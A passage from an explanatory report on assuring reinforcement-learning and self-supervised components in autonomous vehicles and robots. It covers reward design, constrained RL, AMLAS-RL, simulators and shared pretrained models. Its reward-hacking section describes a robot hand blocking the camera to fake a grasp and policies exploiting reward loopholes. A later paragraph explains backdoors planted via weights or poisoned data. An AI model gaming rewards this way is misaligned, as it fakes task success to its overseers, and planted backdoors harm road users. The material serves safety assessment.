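J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. E means the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

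Bora sets the discount factor γ to 0.99, a common choice. At twenty steps a second, a collision three seconds away is 60 steps away, so its penalty counts for 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, of its full value. The penalty for a collision 30 seconds away counts for about 0.2%. Engineers mostly choose γ to make training work well, but it also determines how far ahead a danger can be and still influence the policy.

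### The reward as a specification

One advantage of a reward over a training set as a specification is that it is often a short formula, which a reviewer can check before training starts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) checked rewards from published research on self-driving cars. It collected 19 papers, examined ten closely, and in nine of those could compare the total reward for two simple drives, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it travels halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

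It is easy to write such a reward by accident. Suppose the team awards one point for every 100 m of a 10 km trip and, like Knox and colleagues, ignores discounting when checking the totals. A completed trip earns 100 points and a parked car earns none. A crash halfway earns 50 points minus a penalty C. If a share p of trips finish safely and the rest crash halfway, driving and parking score the same when

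p × 100 + (1 − p) × (50 − C) = 0

| Penalty C | Total for a crash halfway | Crash rate at which driving and parking score the same |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | +10 | None: driving scores higher even if every trip ends in a crash |
| 150 | −100 | One crash per 15 km |
| 10,000,000 | about −10,000,000 | One crash per million km |

Few people who set the penalty at 150 points would realise that it allows a crash every 15 km. On this measure, even the strictest of the nine published rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would. The estimate is rough, one of the nine tasks was a racing video game, and none of the papers described a product. But the check takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and a safety assessor could ask for it.

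Researchers have a reason to keep crash penalties low, because a policy that drives badly at first and loses ten million points for every crash scores highest by not moving. In *DriveMind* (2025), comparison systems whose only reward signal was a collision penalty learned to drive at almost zero speed. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value.

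In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function also included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, in addition to outcomes people care about. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that explained their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy behaved well. In terms of the V-model, they changed the requirement until the implementation met it. Knox and colleagues accept this when watching the policy has changed the designers' understanding of the task. Otherwise, they warn, the reward may work only with the algorithm and conditions used in the trials.

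### Reward hacking

A policy can also earn a high reward without doing the intended task, by exploiting a loophole in the reward function. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this reward hacking. Knox and colleagues find the term unfair because the agent has correctly optimised a flawed reward function. In a well-known case from 2017, people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it.

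Developers now often replace the human judge with a learned reward model, a network that scores camera images of the robot against a written instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a reward model called Robometer to train policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. For comparison, they trained other policies on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They then ran 120 trials of each kind of policy on a real robot arm.

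| Training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed, and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of the result | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's score, repaired | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer almost three times as often. A developer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that training had worked. Wrong-drawer failures differed by 14.2 percentage points between Robometer's score and the simulator's record, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

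The usual check on the reward model would not have revealed the problem either. Given one successful attempt and one failure by the initial policy in simulation, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most of those failures the robot achieved very little. When it had opened the upper drawer, which was the wrong one, the figure fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Luo and colleagues explain that training favours any outcome that scores better than the attempts it replaces. Opening the wrong drawer scored far better than fumbling, so training replaced some of the fumbling with successes and some with wrong-drawer failures.

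The explanation led to a check that developers can run before training, using only attempts by the initial policy. The check's prediction held in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it. They also repaired the reward by re-rendering the images with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, so moving the wrong drawer earned no reward. The repair closes this particular loophole, which someone had to discover first.

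In Bora's study of a humanoid robot, exploiting a loophole in the reward also improved the other statistics. After Bora removed the reward term for the waist joint, the policy held the waist twisted at its 45° limit on every step. It earned more reward than the corrected policy (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%), so someone had to look at the waist to notice the problem.

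Before training a network to plan a car's path, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto looked for loopholes in the standard benchmark score they wanted to use as the reward (*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*). The score compares a planned path with paths that people have rated, but only at three and five seconds ahead, so a path could stray from the rated paths in between without losing points. It also counts only the best match among up to three rated paths. For training, they checked the path at every second and averaged over the rated paths, giving more weight to those that people preferred.

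### Learning from its own mistakes

A policy learns that an action is bad by trying it, so training algorithms add random variation to the actions. An early version of the braking policy would hit the pedestrian repeatedly. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, compare this with a child who learns not to touch a hot surface after getting burnt. They warn that if engineers forbid risky actions during training, the system may never find the safest action and may be left with its designers' possibly over-cautious idea of safety.

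A simulator makes the agent's mistakes harmless and lets it learn much faster. Helsing, a European defence company, trained an agent for air combat by having it fight copies of itself. The company's vice president for AI told *European Security & Defence* that the agent had gathered the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours (*Saab flies Gripen E with AI*, 2025).

Random variation can also distort the measurements developers take during training. Bora's humanoid was supposed to lift one foot, and the training log showed the foot reaching 61–69% of its target height. But the random variation had been tipping the foot onto its toe, and without it the policy did not lift the foot at all. Evidence for a safety case therefore has to come from the policy exactly as it will run in use.

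Exploration also affects the training data, because a policy's actions determine which states it visits. An outsider can compare the detector's images with a catalogue of scenarios before training starts, but the policy's data does not exist until the policy acts. If the braking policy learns early on to stop 20 m short of pedestrians, it will gather almost no experience of them at 5 m, and it may act badly when a child runs out at that distance.

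Lu and colleagues had a version of this problem. Their planner first learned to imitate one recorded path per scene, and the alternatives it proposed were all small variations on the same manoeuvre, so reinforcement learning had little to compare. When they made the planner propose paths for eight intentions in every scene, such as turning, changing lanes or slowing down, its benchmark score on scenes held back from training rose from 7.68 to 8.21. Versions that explored one intention at a time peaked at lower scores and then declined before training ended.

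This makes it hard to follow the order of the V-model, in which engineers settle the data requirements before they build anything. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, point out that the reward, designed at a later stage, influences what the policy explores and so changes the data that the earlier stage was meant to control. They leave the solution to future work. The vocabulary of assurance also assumed fixed data sets. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network, reworded one of its objectives for autonomous systems because the phrase "training, test and verification data" implied supervised learning.

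### Safety over a sequence of actions

Testers can mark the detector one image at a time, but whether a single action by the policy is safe often depends on the actions that follow, so they have to judge the whole approach to a pedestrian. Suppose the car is 28 m from the pedestrian, travelling at 15 m/s, and the policy does not brake. The car needs 26.25 m to stop, so it will stop in time if the policy brakes fully within the next two cycles, but it will hit the pedestrian if the policy waits for ten.

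Even if a reinforcement learning policy could only brake or not brake, its 40 decisions in two seconds of driving could form about 1.1 trillion different sequences to judge. Each action also changes the next input, so small errors can compound. The National Academies say that reinforcement learning can find highly effective controllers for complex systems, but warn that these controllers may become unstable and cause crashes.

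The detector had its own requirement, to report a pedestrian at 30 m. Imrie and colleagues argue that when a policy controls the whole vehicle, its requirements are largely those of the vehicle, such as reaching the destination without a collision. This leaves little to specify and test at the lower levels of the V, where engineers would normally deal with smaller pieces. A policy that controls only the steering leaves more to do at those levels. Imrie and colleagues also want the failure log to record sequences of states, since the action that caused a collision may have come long before it.

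### Simulators and repeated training runs

Computer-generated images can mislead a detector because they differ from real ones. Simulators pose a further problem for a policy, because training searches for any behaviour that earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that depends on the simulator's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists impossible behaviour caused by simulator bugs among the common faults, and suggests checking whether a simple scripted policy can reproduce it.

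The error can be an inaccurate parameter rather than a bug. Suppose the simulated brakes achieve 6 m/s² and the reward favours quick progress. The policy gets the most reward by starting its response at the last possible moment, 26.25 m from the pedestrian. If the real brakes achieve only 5 m/s², the car needs 30 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. An engineer writing the rule by hand would probably have added a margin, but training tends to remove any margin that the reward does not encourage.

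The drawer experiments show roughly how large the gap between simulation and reality can be. The initial policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of simulated attempts but only 10.8% of attempts on the real arm. After training on Robometer's score, these rates rose to about 27% and 17.5%. The simulator was useful for comparing methods, since it correctly predicted that this training would increase wrong-drawer failures. But a safety requirement usually sets an absolute limit, and the simulated success rates were well above the real ones.

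Traffic is harder to simulate than a drawer, because other drivers react. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that cars in replayed traffic recordings ignore the robotaxi, so Waymo uses simulated road users that respond to it. Someone then has to show that they respond as people would. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the self-driving company Waabi gives its simulator a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on its own method of pairing simulated drives with real ones. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, said that companies should have to prove that their simulators are realistic before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. A single score has the same weakness as a single accuracy figure, because the remaining 0.3% may lie in the rare situations for which people most need a simulator.

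Training runs also differ from one another, because random actions add to the variation caused by random starting weights. The same reward and simulator may produce a good policy in one run and a poor one in another. Luo and colleagues therefore trained up to eight policies for each reward and included the differences between them in their margins of error. Bora's measurements come from a single line of training, so they show that the faults can happen but not how often.

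This variation can mislead a team that trains several policies and keeps the best. Suppose ten policies all have a true success rate of 58%, and the team tests each one 1,000 times against a 60% requirement. The chance that at least one passes by luck is about two in three. A fresh set of tests on the chosen policy would probably show that it doesn't meet the requirement.

### Capping the expected cost

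So far, a single number has had to cover progress and safety together, which is why the crash penalty was so hard to set. Constrained reinforcement learning separates them. Each step produces a reward r and a cost c, for example 1 for each step in a dangerous place and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then solves

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

A typical method multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the weight while the average cost is above the cap d and lowers it when the average is below. The team can then set a limit in units a safety engineer can discuss, such as 20 steps in danger per mission, instead of guessing how many points a crash is worth.

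The limit applies to an average, however. Suppose 90% of missions spend 10 steps in danger and 10% spend 110. The mean is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 9 + 11 = 20

The policy meets the cap exactly, although one mission in ten spends more than five times the limit in danger. If the cargo starts to suffer damage at 20 steps, that is a poor result. A better constraint would cap the probability that a mission spends more than 20 steps in danger at, say, 1%, and this policy would fail it. Imrie and colleagues list such limits on the probability of catastrophic failure among the alternatives. They are harder to train for and to check because the failures are rare. All of these constraints also cover only the conditions in the simulator, and the policy may break them many times during training. Shielding addresses individual actions directly by having another component override dangerous ones.

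### From a safety argument to a worked example

The first attempts to build a safety case around reinforcement learning were quite abstract. In 2018 John Bragg, of the missile maker MBDA, and Ibrahim Habli, of the University of York, proposed a safety argument for a system that keeps learning while it operates. They supported their top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, with four others: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change its configuration safely, it can otherwise move safely to a fail-safe state, and that state is itself safe.

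Bragg and Habli acknowledged that they left all four claims without evidence, and they described the difficulties behind them. A reward that is too protective may remove the benefit of learning, while one that is too permissive increases the risk. The system can fail safely only if warning signs appear before an accident and it recognises them. They also asked whether such a system should update its own safety case as it learns. Their paper is now mainly of historical interest, because developers can avoid many of these problems by freezing the policy before use.

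In 2025 Imrie and colleagues, also at York, offered a more practical process called AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, York's staged method for building a safety argument for a component trained by supervised learning. They demonstrated it on a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels, which has to reach a goal among eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all placed at random. The vehicle has enough energy for 250 steps. The policy receives 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel.

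There are three safety requirements. The vehicle shall reach the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 60%, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle with a probability of no more than 10%. The developers then wrote a reward for each step:

reward = β × (reduction in distance to the goal) − 0.1 if in an unsafe zone − 10 if it hits the obstacle

where β is a scaling factor. A comparison with the requirements shows how loosely the two correspond. Under this reward, one collision costs as much as 100 steps in unsafe zones, an exchange rate that appears nowhere in the requirements. The reward does not mention energy, the policy's inputs do not include it, and training episodes could last 500 steps, twice the energy supply. Nor does anything special happen at the twentieth step in an unsafe zone. An engineer can trace each requirement to some part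 of the process, but the reward does not express the limits that the vehicle has to meet.

The development team trained the policy and ran 1,000 trials. A separate verification team then ran its own trials, following a plan the developers had not seen. In 250 of these trials, the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials near the obstacle |
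|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Steps in unsafe zones (mean) | at most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the policy generally met its requirements but violated two of them near the obstacle, and they advise returning to the planning stage. The process found a weakness that the random trials had not revealed, but this depended on a second team deliberately looking for a hard situation.

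Some of the passes and failures in the table are uncertain because there were too few trials. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 63%. The developers therefore could not tell whether they had met the 60% requirement. Shrinking the margin to 0.2 points would take about 230,000 trials. The apparent failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain, because 57.6% of 250 trials has a margin of about 6 points. The collision rate of 7.6% in the same trials counts as a pass, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as almost 11%.

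The unsafe-zone requirement limits every mission, but the results give only a mean. As the example with 10 and 110 steps showed, a mean of 15.94 is compatible with many missions far above 20. The mean of 23.48 near the obstacle does show that the policy broke the requirement, because a mean above 20 is possible only if at least one mission exceeded 20. But the means cannot show that the policy met the requirement anywhere else. The team could fix this by using the same trials to report the share of missions above 20 steps.

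The verifiers also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from the results of 5,000 further trials, and used it to calculate a success rate of 60.4% and a collision rate of 5.8%. Any error in the trials or the simplification also affects these figures. Imrie and colleagues assumed that the simulator captured the vehicle perfectly, which was fair because the vehicle existed only in simulation. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

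### Evidence from aircraft and cars in use

Companies have tested reinforcement learning outside the laboratory. Helsing (2025) announced that its air-combat agent, Centaur, had taken control of a Gripen E fighter jet over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Airframer, a trade publication, reports three flights against a second Gripen, with speeds, angles and starting positions varied in the last. A safety pilot was on standby, and Centaur prompted the pilot to fire instead of firing itself. Saab (2025), which makes the aircraft, presented the flights as proof that it can update the Gripen's software quickly "without disregarding safety requirements".

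The public case for safety therefore relies mainly on the pilot and the aircraft's existing safeguards. That is reasonable for a test flight, but three flights provide very little evidence of how often Centaur would make a dangerous mistake without a pilot. The machine-learning standards being developed for civil aviation so far do not cover reinforcement learning.

The published evidence for Li Auto's planner is the benchmark score on 100 held-back driving sequences. It shows that the planned paths came closer to what human raters preferred. The car never drove those paths, so the score does not show what would have happened if it had.

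Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company trains its driving system by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a separate model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. On the road, another layer of software checks every planned path. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before releasing a safety-relevant update. Waymo also reports that, over more than 100 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, its vehicles had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers.

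Most of this evidence concerns the finished vehicle and would be equally valid for a system trained another way. This is a strength because a flaw in the reward or the simulator should eventually show up in how the car drives. Whether Waymo finds the flaw before release depends on how independent its checks are. Waymo argues that without a good Critic the driving system risks "grading its own homework", but the driving system, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. If that model is wrong about a situation, all three may be wrong in the same way.

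A system with a good overall record can also have a serious weakness in one type of situation. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's driverless cars on freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo has since taken its cars off freeways in every city where they used them. The incidents cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning in particular, because Waymo also learns from recorded driving.

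## What does self-supervised learning make harder to assure?

A reviewer can read a reward function, but self-supervised learning has no equivalent, because the training targets come from the data and nobody writes down what the finished network should do. Suppose the team rebuilds its pedestrian detector from a large vision network that another company trained on unlabelled video, instead of starting from random weights. The team needs far fewer labelled images of its own, but most of the detector's training was unrelated to braking for people.

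### The main training tasks

In masked reconstruction, the training program cuts an image into small squares, hides many of them and gives the network the rest. The network fills in the hidden squares, and the program compares the result with the original. A simple measure of the error is the average difference per pixel:

L = (|p₁ − t₁| + |p₂ − t₂| + … + |p_N − t_N|) / N

N is the number of hidden pixels, p is the brightness the network predicts for each pixel, and t is the true brightness. Training adjusts the weights to make L smaller. To fill in the lower half of a car, the network has to learn something about the shape of cars.

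Many newer models predict features instead of pixels. Features are the numbers a network uses internally to represent part of an image. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that learned this way from more than a million hours of internet video. Its loss has the same form as L, but compares predicted and target features for the hidden parts of a clip. A second copy of the network processes the whole clip to calculate the targets. The two copies could reduce the loss to zero by giving every clip identical features. To prevent this, the training program adjusts only the first copy directly and sets the second copy's weights to a slowly moving average of the first's.

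In contrastive learning, the program makes two altered versions of an image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give both versions similar features and different images different features. The choice of alterations acts as an unwritten requirement. If the program changes colours at random, the network learns to ignore colour, which may suit a pedestrian detector but is a poor start for reading traffic lights.

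A network can also learn by predicting what happens next in a video. Researchers use the term "world model" for a network that predicts how its surroundings will change, especially one that can predict the effects of different actions. *GASP* (2025) applies the idea to driving by training a network to predict which parts of the space around the car will be occupied and which features DINOv2, a public vision model, would assign to them.

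### From pretrained network to car or robot arm

Developers can freeze the pretrained network and train only a small new part on top of it, or continue training all the weights. *GASP* tests both. A frozen network is easier to assure because its weights don't change, so earlier test results still apply to it.

Assran and colleagues froze their network and added a predictor with about 300 million weights. They trained it on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the gripper's position. The predictor estimates the features of the next frame for a given movement. An operator gives the system a picture of the desired result. The system uses the predictor to test many sequences of movements and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture. It makes the first movement, takes a new image and plans again.

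The arm reached, grasped and moved objects in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. In three reaching tests it came within 4 cm of the target. However, the planner scores a sequence only by how closely its end matches the picture, so it does not penalise knocking over a glass on the way unless the glass appears in the final image. The grasping and moving tests had only ten trials per task, and even ten successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

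*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces actions. It starts from Cosmos-Reason, a general model that learned from 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video, and also from 24,700 video samples about driving. The developers then trained it on driving examples with written reasons for each decision, and finished with reinforcement learning. The final model produces a short explanation and a path for about the next six seconds.

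### What disappears with the labels

A label records what someone wants the network to do, such as report a person at a particular place in an image. A reviewer can check whether the label is wrong, and can count how many labelled people use wheelchairs. Unlabelled video has no record of the intended output, and there is too much of it to inspect. Someone watching eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 500 years to get through a million hours of video.

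Assran and colleagues filtered their largest source, a collection of YouTube videos, with software that selected scenes similar to those in four existing data sets, which mostly show human activities such as cooking. This raised the average score of a smaller test model by 1.4 points, so it was a sensible choice for a general video model. But someone assuring an emergency brake can't learn from it how many pedestrians the training videos show at dusk, or whether they show any from the height of a car's camera.

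The team can still apply a scenario catalogue, as the National Academies propose, to the labelled images it uses for fine-tuning, but the catalogue would describe only the last and smallest part of the detector's training data.

### A pedestrian in 0.05% of the image

The training task also differs from the safety task. Take a camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels. An adult 30 m away, the distance in the detection requirement, takes up about 20 by 50 pixels:

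(20 × 50) / (1920 × 1080) = 1,000 / 2,073,600 ≈ 0.05%

Suppose a network reconstructs the whole image with an average error of 0.02, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. It then paints empty road where the pedestrian stands, which raises the error in those 1,000 pixels to 0.3. The average becomes

0.9995 × 0.02 + 0.0005 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0201

Erasing a person has increased the loss by less than 1%. A slightly better rendering of the trees and asphalt would cancel the increase.

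Low resolution makes this worse. Assran and colleagues trained mostly on frames of 256 by 256 pixels and raised the resolution only at the end. If the team squeezed its camera image to that size, the pedestrian would measure about 3 by 12 pixels, smaller than one of the 16-by-16-pixel squares into which the network divides each frame.

A self-supervised network can learn to reproduce unimportant details while missing ones that matter for the task. *World Models* (2018) reports that an unsupervised network reproduced the brick pattern on the walls of one video game but left out road tiles that mattered for driving in another. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) describes the penalty for neglecting a small but important part of the image as "almost negligible".

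In *ConsisDrive*, Yang and Zhang (2026) measured the effect in a model that generates driving videos. They marked the important parts of each frame with boxes around cars, people and other objects. In some training steps, the loss counted only errors inside the boxes. They then ran a detector trained on real video on the generated videos.

| Video examined | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Real | 46.90 |
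| Generated, with extra weight on objects | 41.38 |
| Generated, without the extra weight | 36.85 |

The extra weight closed about 45% of the gap to real video. The score covers all types of object, so the gain for pedestrians alone may be larger or smaller. The fix also depends on bounding boxes, so the developers again need labels and have to decide which objects count.

### Training tasks that keep small objects in view

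Other researchers choose the important pixels without labels. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) covers parts of an image, measures how much an existing controller's action changes, and gives the most influential pixels more weight in the loss. The method makes no assumption about what an important object looks like. For the emergency brake, though, it would carry over the existing controller's blind spots. If covering a wheelchair user doesn't change the controller's action, those pixels get no extra weight, and the world model may not learn to represent that person.

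A model that predicts features does not have to reproduce details such as every leaf on a tree. Assran and colleagues want their model to focus on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and to ignore what is not. That should help with a pedestrian walking steadily across the road, but it may help less with a child who suddenly runs out, which is both dangerous and hard to predict.

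In small-scale experiments, *Contrastive World Models* (2026) compared a contrastive method with Dreamer, a well-known world model that reconstructs pixels. The two did equally well with simple images, but the contrastive method did much better when the images included distracting objects or moving backgrounds. According to *StarWM* (2026), methods without reconstruction can also lose key information. StarWM reconstructs only the regions that a learned attention mechanism selects. The mechanism divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, which its developers admit can be too coarse for tiny objects. On the car's image, each cell would measure 240 by 135 pixels, and the pedestrian would fill about 3% of one.

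Fine-tuning on the actual task can also bring neglected information back. *ReDrive* (2026) tested this by freezing a vision network and training a new path planner on top of it, before and after training the network further on driving, including the prediction of future scenes. The planner scored 86.7 on a driving benchmark with the original pretrained network and 90.2 with the further-trained one. Since the planner was new each time, the improvement came from the network's features and did not depend on one particular planner.

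Learning from recorded driving teaches a network what drivers usually do, which may differ from what is safe. *Alpamayo-R1* calls imitation "only a proxy" for the goal behind the expert's behaviour. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that had learned to continue recorded traffic. When a pedestrian crossed the road, the simulated car began to yield but still hit them. After the model was trained further with reinforcement learning, the car yielded fully. This is a single example, and adding reinforcement learning brings back the problem of writing a good reward.

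After fine-tuning, the team can directly measure how often the emergency brake's network misses small and distant pedestrians. A low pretraining loss is very weak evidence that such misses are rare.

### One pretrained model in many products

Few companies can afford to train a vision network on a million hours of video, so many start from the same public models. The vision network in *DriveZero* (2026), a driving system, learned by copying the features of four of them: DINOv3, SigLIP2, SAM and Depth Anything V2. *GASP* uses DINOv2, from the same family as DINOv3. Waymo uses Google's Gemini to train the part of its model that interprets unusual scenes. Waymo also uses large "teacher" models to train the smaller "student" models that run in the car, so a teacher's mistake can reach the car even though teacher and student share no weights.

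*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested whether pretrained networks remain vulnerable to attack after they are adapted to new tasks. The researchers attacked the networks with small changes to images, designed to cause errors, then froze the networks, trained a new output layer for other tasks and repeated the attacks. Networks that were vulnerable at first largely remained so. In one of the more robust networks, attacks tailored to each image reduced performance by 54% on the original task and 56% on the new ones. Adding a single pattern to every image reduced performance by 36% and 43%, respectively.

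Developers who build on the same pretrained model can all learn of a flaw from one test, but sharing a model also weakens redundancy. Suppose a carmaker buys detectors from two suppliers, and each misses 1% of pedestrians. If the misses were independent, both detectors would miss the same person 0.01% of the time. If both suppliers used the same pretrained network and it caused 80% of their misses, both would miss the same person about 0.8% of the time, or 80 times as often. The carmaker couldn't tell this from the suppliers' names or the rest of their software, so it has to ask where the weights came from.

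An attacker could also plant a backdoor, a flaw that leaves the network behaving normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular sticker on a sign. They could do this by altering the weights or by adding prepared material to the training data, which is easier when the data come from the open internet. Tests derived from the requirements would almost certainly not include the trigger, and nobody would find it by reading the weights.

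*Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System* (2025) lists unauthorised changes to a model's weights as a security risk that could lead to loss of control. The team can use a cryptographic fingerprint of the file to check that nobody has altered the model since its release, but not to check that the supplier's training data were clean. The team should not rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, since other weaknesses can survive adaptation.

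### Buying a network from a supplier who did not know its use

Carmakers usually give a supplier a specification for the part they are buying. The supplier of a general vision network, however, did not design it for emergency braking and may never learn that someone has used it for that. The network's documentation may report average accuracy on public benchmarks but not how accurately it detects pedestrians at 30 m.

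The *Concept Paper*, provisional guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), advises aviation companies to compare a trained model's original behaviour, operating conditions and performance with those of the new application before reusing it. They should also check whether the documentation is good enough for the required integrity level and whether the licence permits the use. A company that buys a finished model can rely on the supplier's documents for many of the training objectives, but it has to meet the objectives itself where those documents are insufficient.

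This works best for a model with a specific purpose. Engineers can compare an aircraft detector's operating conditions with those for detecting drones, which is one of EASA's examples. A network trained on cooking lessons and other internet videos has no operational design domain to compare with "daylight, dry roads, up to 15 m/s". If the supplier did not keep records of the network's training data, the team cannot create them afterwards.

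EASA also expects the company to analyse the functions it does not use and prepare to deactivate them. That is straightforward in hand-written code, but the weights that help a pretrained network recognise frying pans may also help it recognise the curve of a wheelchair's wheel. The team can remove a whole output, such as text, but it has no practical way to separate the other unused functions from the ones the detector needs. It can reasonably treat the purchased network as a starting point that comes with little evidence, and collect the evidence from the finished detector.

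### Measured gains

Self-supervised learning also removes some risks. Pretraining without labels cannot pick up annotators' mistakes, such as missing bounding boxes, although fine-tuning still can. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) deliberately corrupted the labels of an image data set and found that self-supervised pretraining helped most when many labels were wrong.

The wider pretraining data can help in bad weather and with faulty sensors. *HilDA* (2026) compares lidar networks that start from random weights with ones that start from different kinds of pretraining. All of them then train on the complete labelled data set, so differences in their scores do not come from some networks having fewer labels. The scores are the percentage overlap between the network's labelling of the scene and the correct labelling.

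| Starting point | Fog | Snow | Interference between lidars | Different lidar | Average of eight conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.0 | 55.5 | 31.6 | 39.4 | 54.2 |
| SLidR, the weakest of five earlier pretraining methods | 65.4 | 56.0 | 41.9 | 38.9 | 56.8 |
| LiMoE, the strongest of the five | 71.1 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 50.7 | 64.8 |

The best earlier method almost doubled the score under interference and added ten points in snow. The weakest made almost no difference in snow and, with a different lidar, did slightly worse than random weights. A developer therefore can't claim the benefit just because a network is pretrained, and even the best network is far from perfect at labelling a snowy scene.

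*Self-Supervised Representation Learning with Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2025) found a similar split in lidar object detection. After fine-tuning, general-purpose methods made little difference to performance or even reduced it, while a method designed for driving improved it. Pretraining that method on a million frames gave slightly worse results than pretraining it on 500,000, possibly because many of the extra scenes were almost the same.

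Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) compared a contrastive method with supervised learning on deliberately corrupted small images. As the corruption grew stronger, the contrastive method's accuracy could fall from about 80% to 40%, while supervised accuracy stayed fairly stable under fog and frost. The researchers attribute this to image alterations in training that did not suit the corruption. The lidar networks also had a full round of supervised training after pretraining, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. The emergency brake team should compare results with and without pretraining on its own camera images before claiming a benefit in the safety case.

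Evidence on unfamiliar inputs is also mixed. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) found in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that self-supervision was better than fully supervised methods at detecting inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. But the National Academies note that self-supervised features capture only the ways the training data varied. If a new object is unusual in a way that nothing in the videos varied, the network may represent it as something familiar. A million hours of video reduces that risk, but no one can list the variations it contains.

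### End-to-end driving and the lost interfaces

Large pretrained models also make it easier to build the whole driving system as one network. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the older design as a series of modules for perception, prediction and planning, which pass each other boxes around objects and the objects' expected paths. An end-to-end design removes these hand-designed interfaces. *Alpamayo-R1* presents this as an advantage because developers can optimise all the parts together and the system can learn to drive from large amounts of data. An end-to-end network can also keep information that an interface would discard. For example, a box around a pedestrian omits which way the person is looking.

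An assessor could use those interfaces to count the detector's misses at 30 m or, after a crash, to find out which part had failed. If the team can see only the final path, it may not notice that the network missed a pedestrian if the car stopped anyway for a red light or the car in front.

Companies disagree about how much this matters. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, while Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's "safety bar at the scale that we operate". Waymo has experience to support this claim, but also a commercial interest in defending its approach. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the public evidence for end-to-end driving still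 consists mainly of benchmark results.

Many new systems restore some of the lost information as intermediate outputs. Waymo's model passes learned features between its parts, but also produces explicit lists of objects, their attributes and road elements. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) takes obstacles, lanes and speed from an end-to-end driving model and passes them to a separate safety layer, a use the model was not designed for. *SUV* (2026) describes a network that generates a path along with video of the expected scene, distances, object types and tracks of individual objects.

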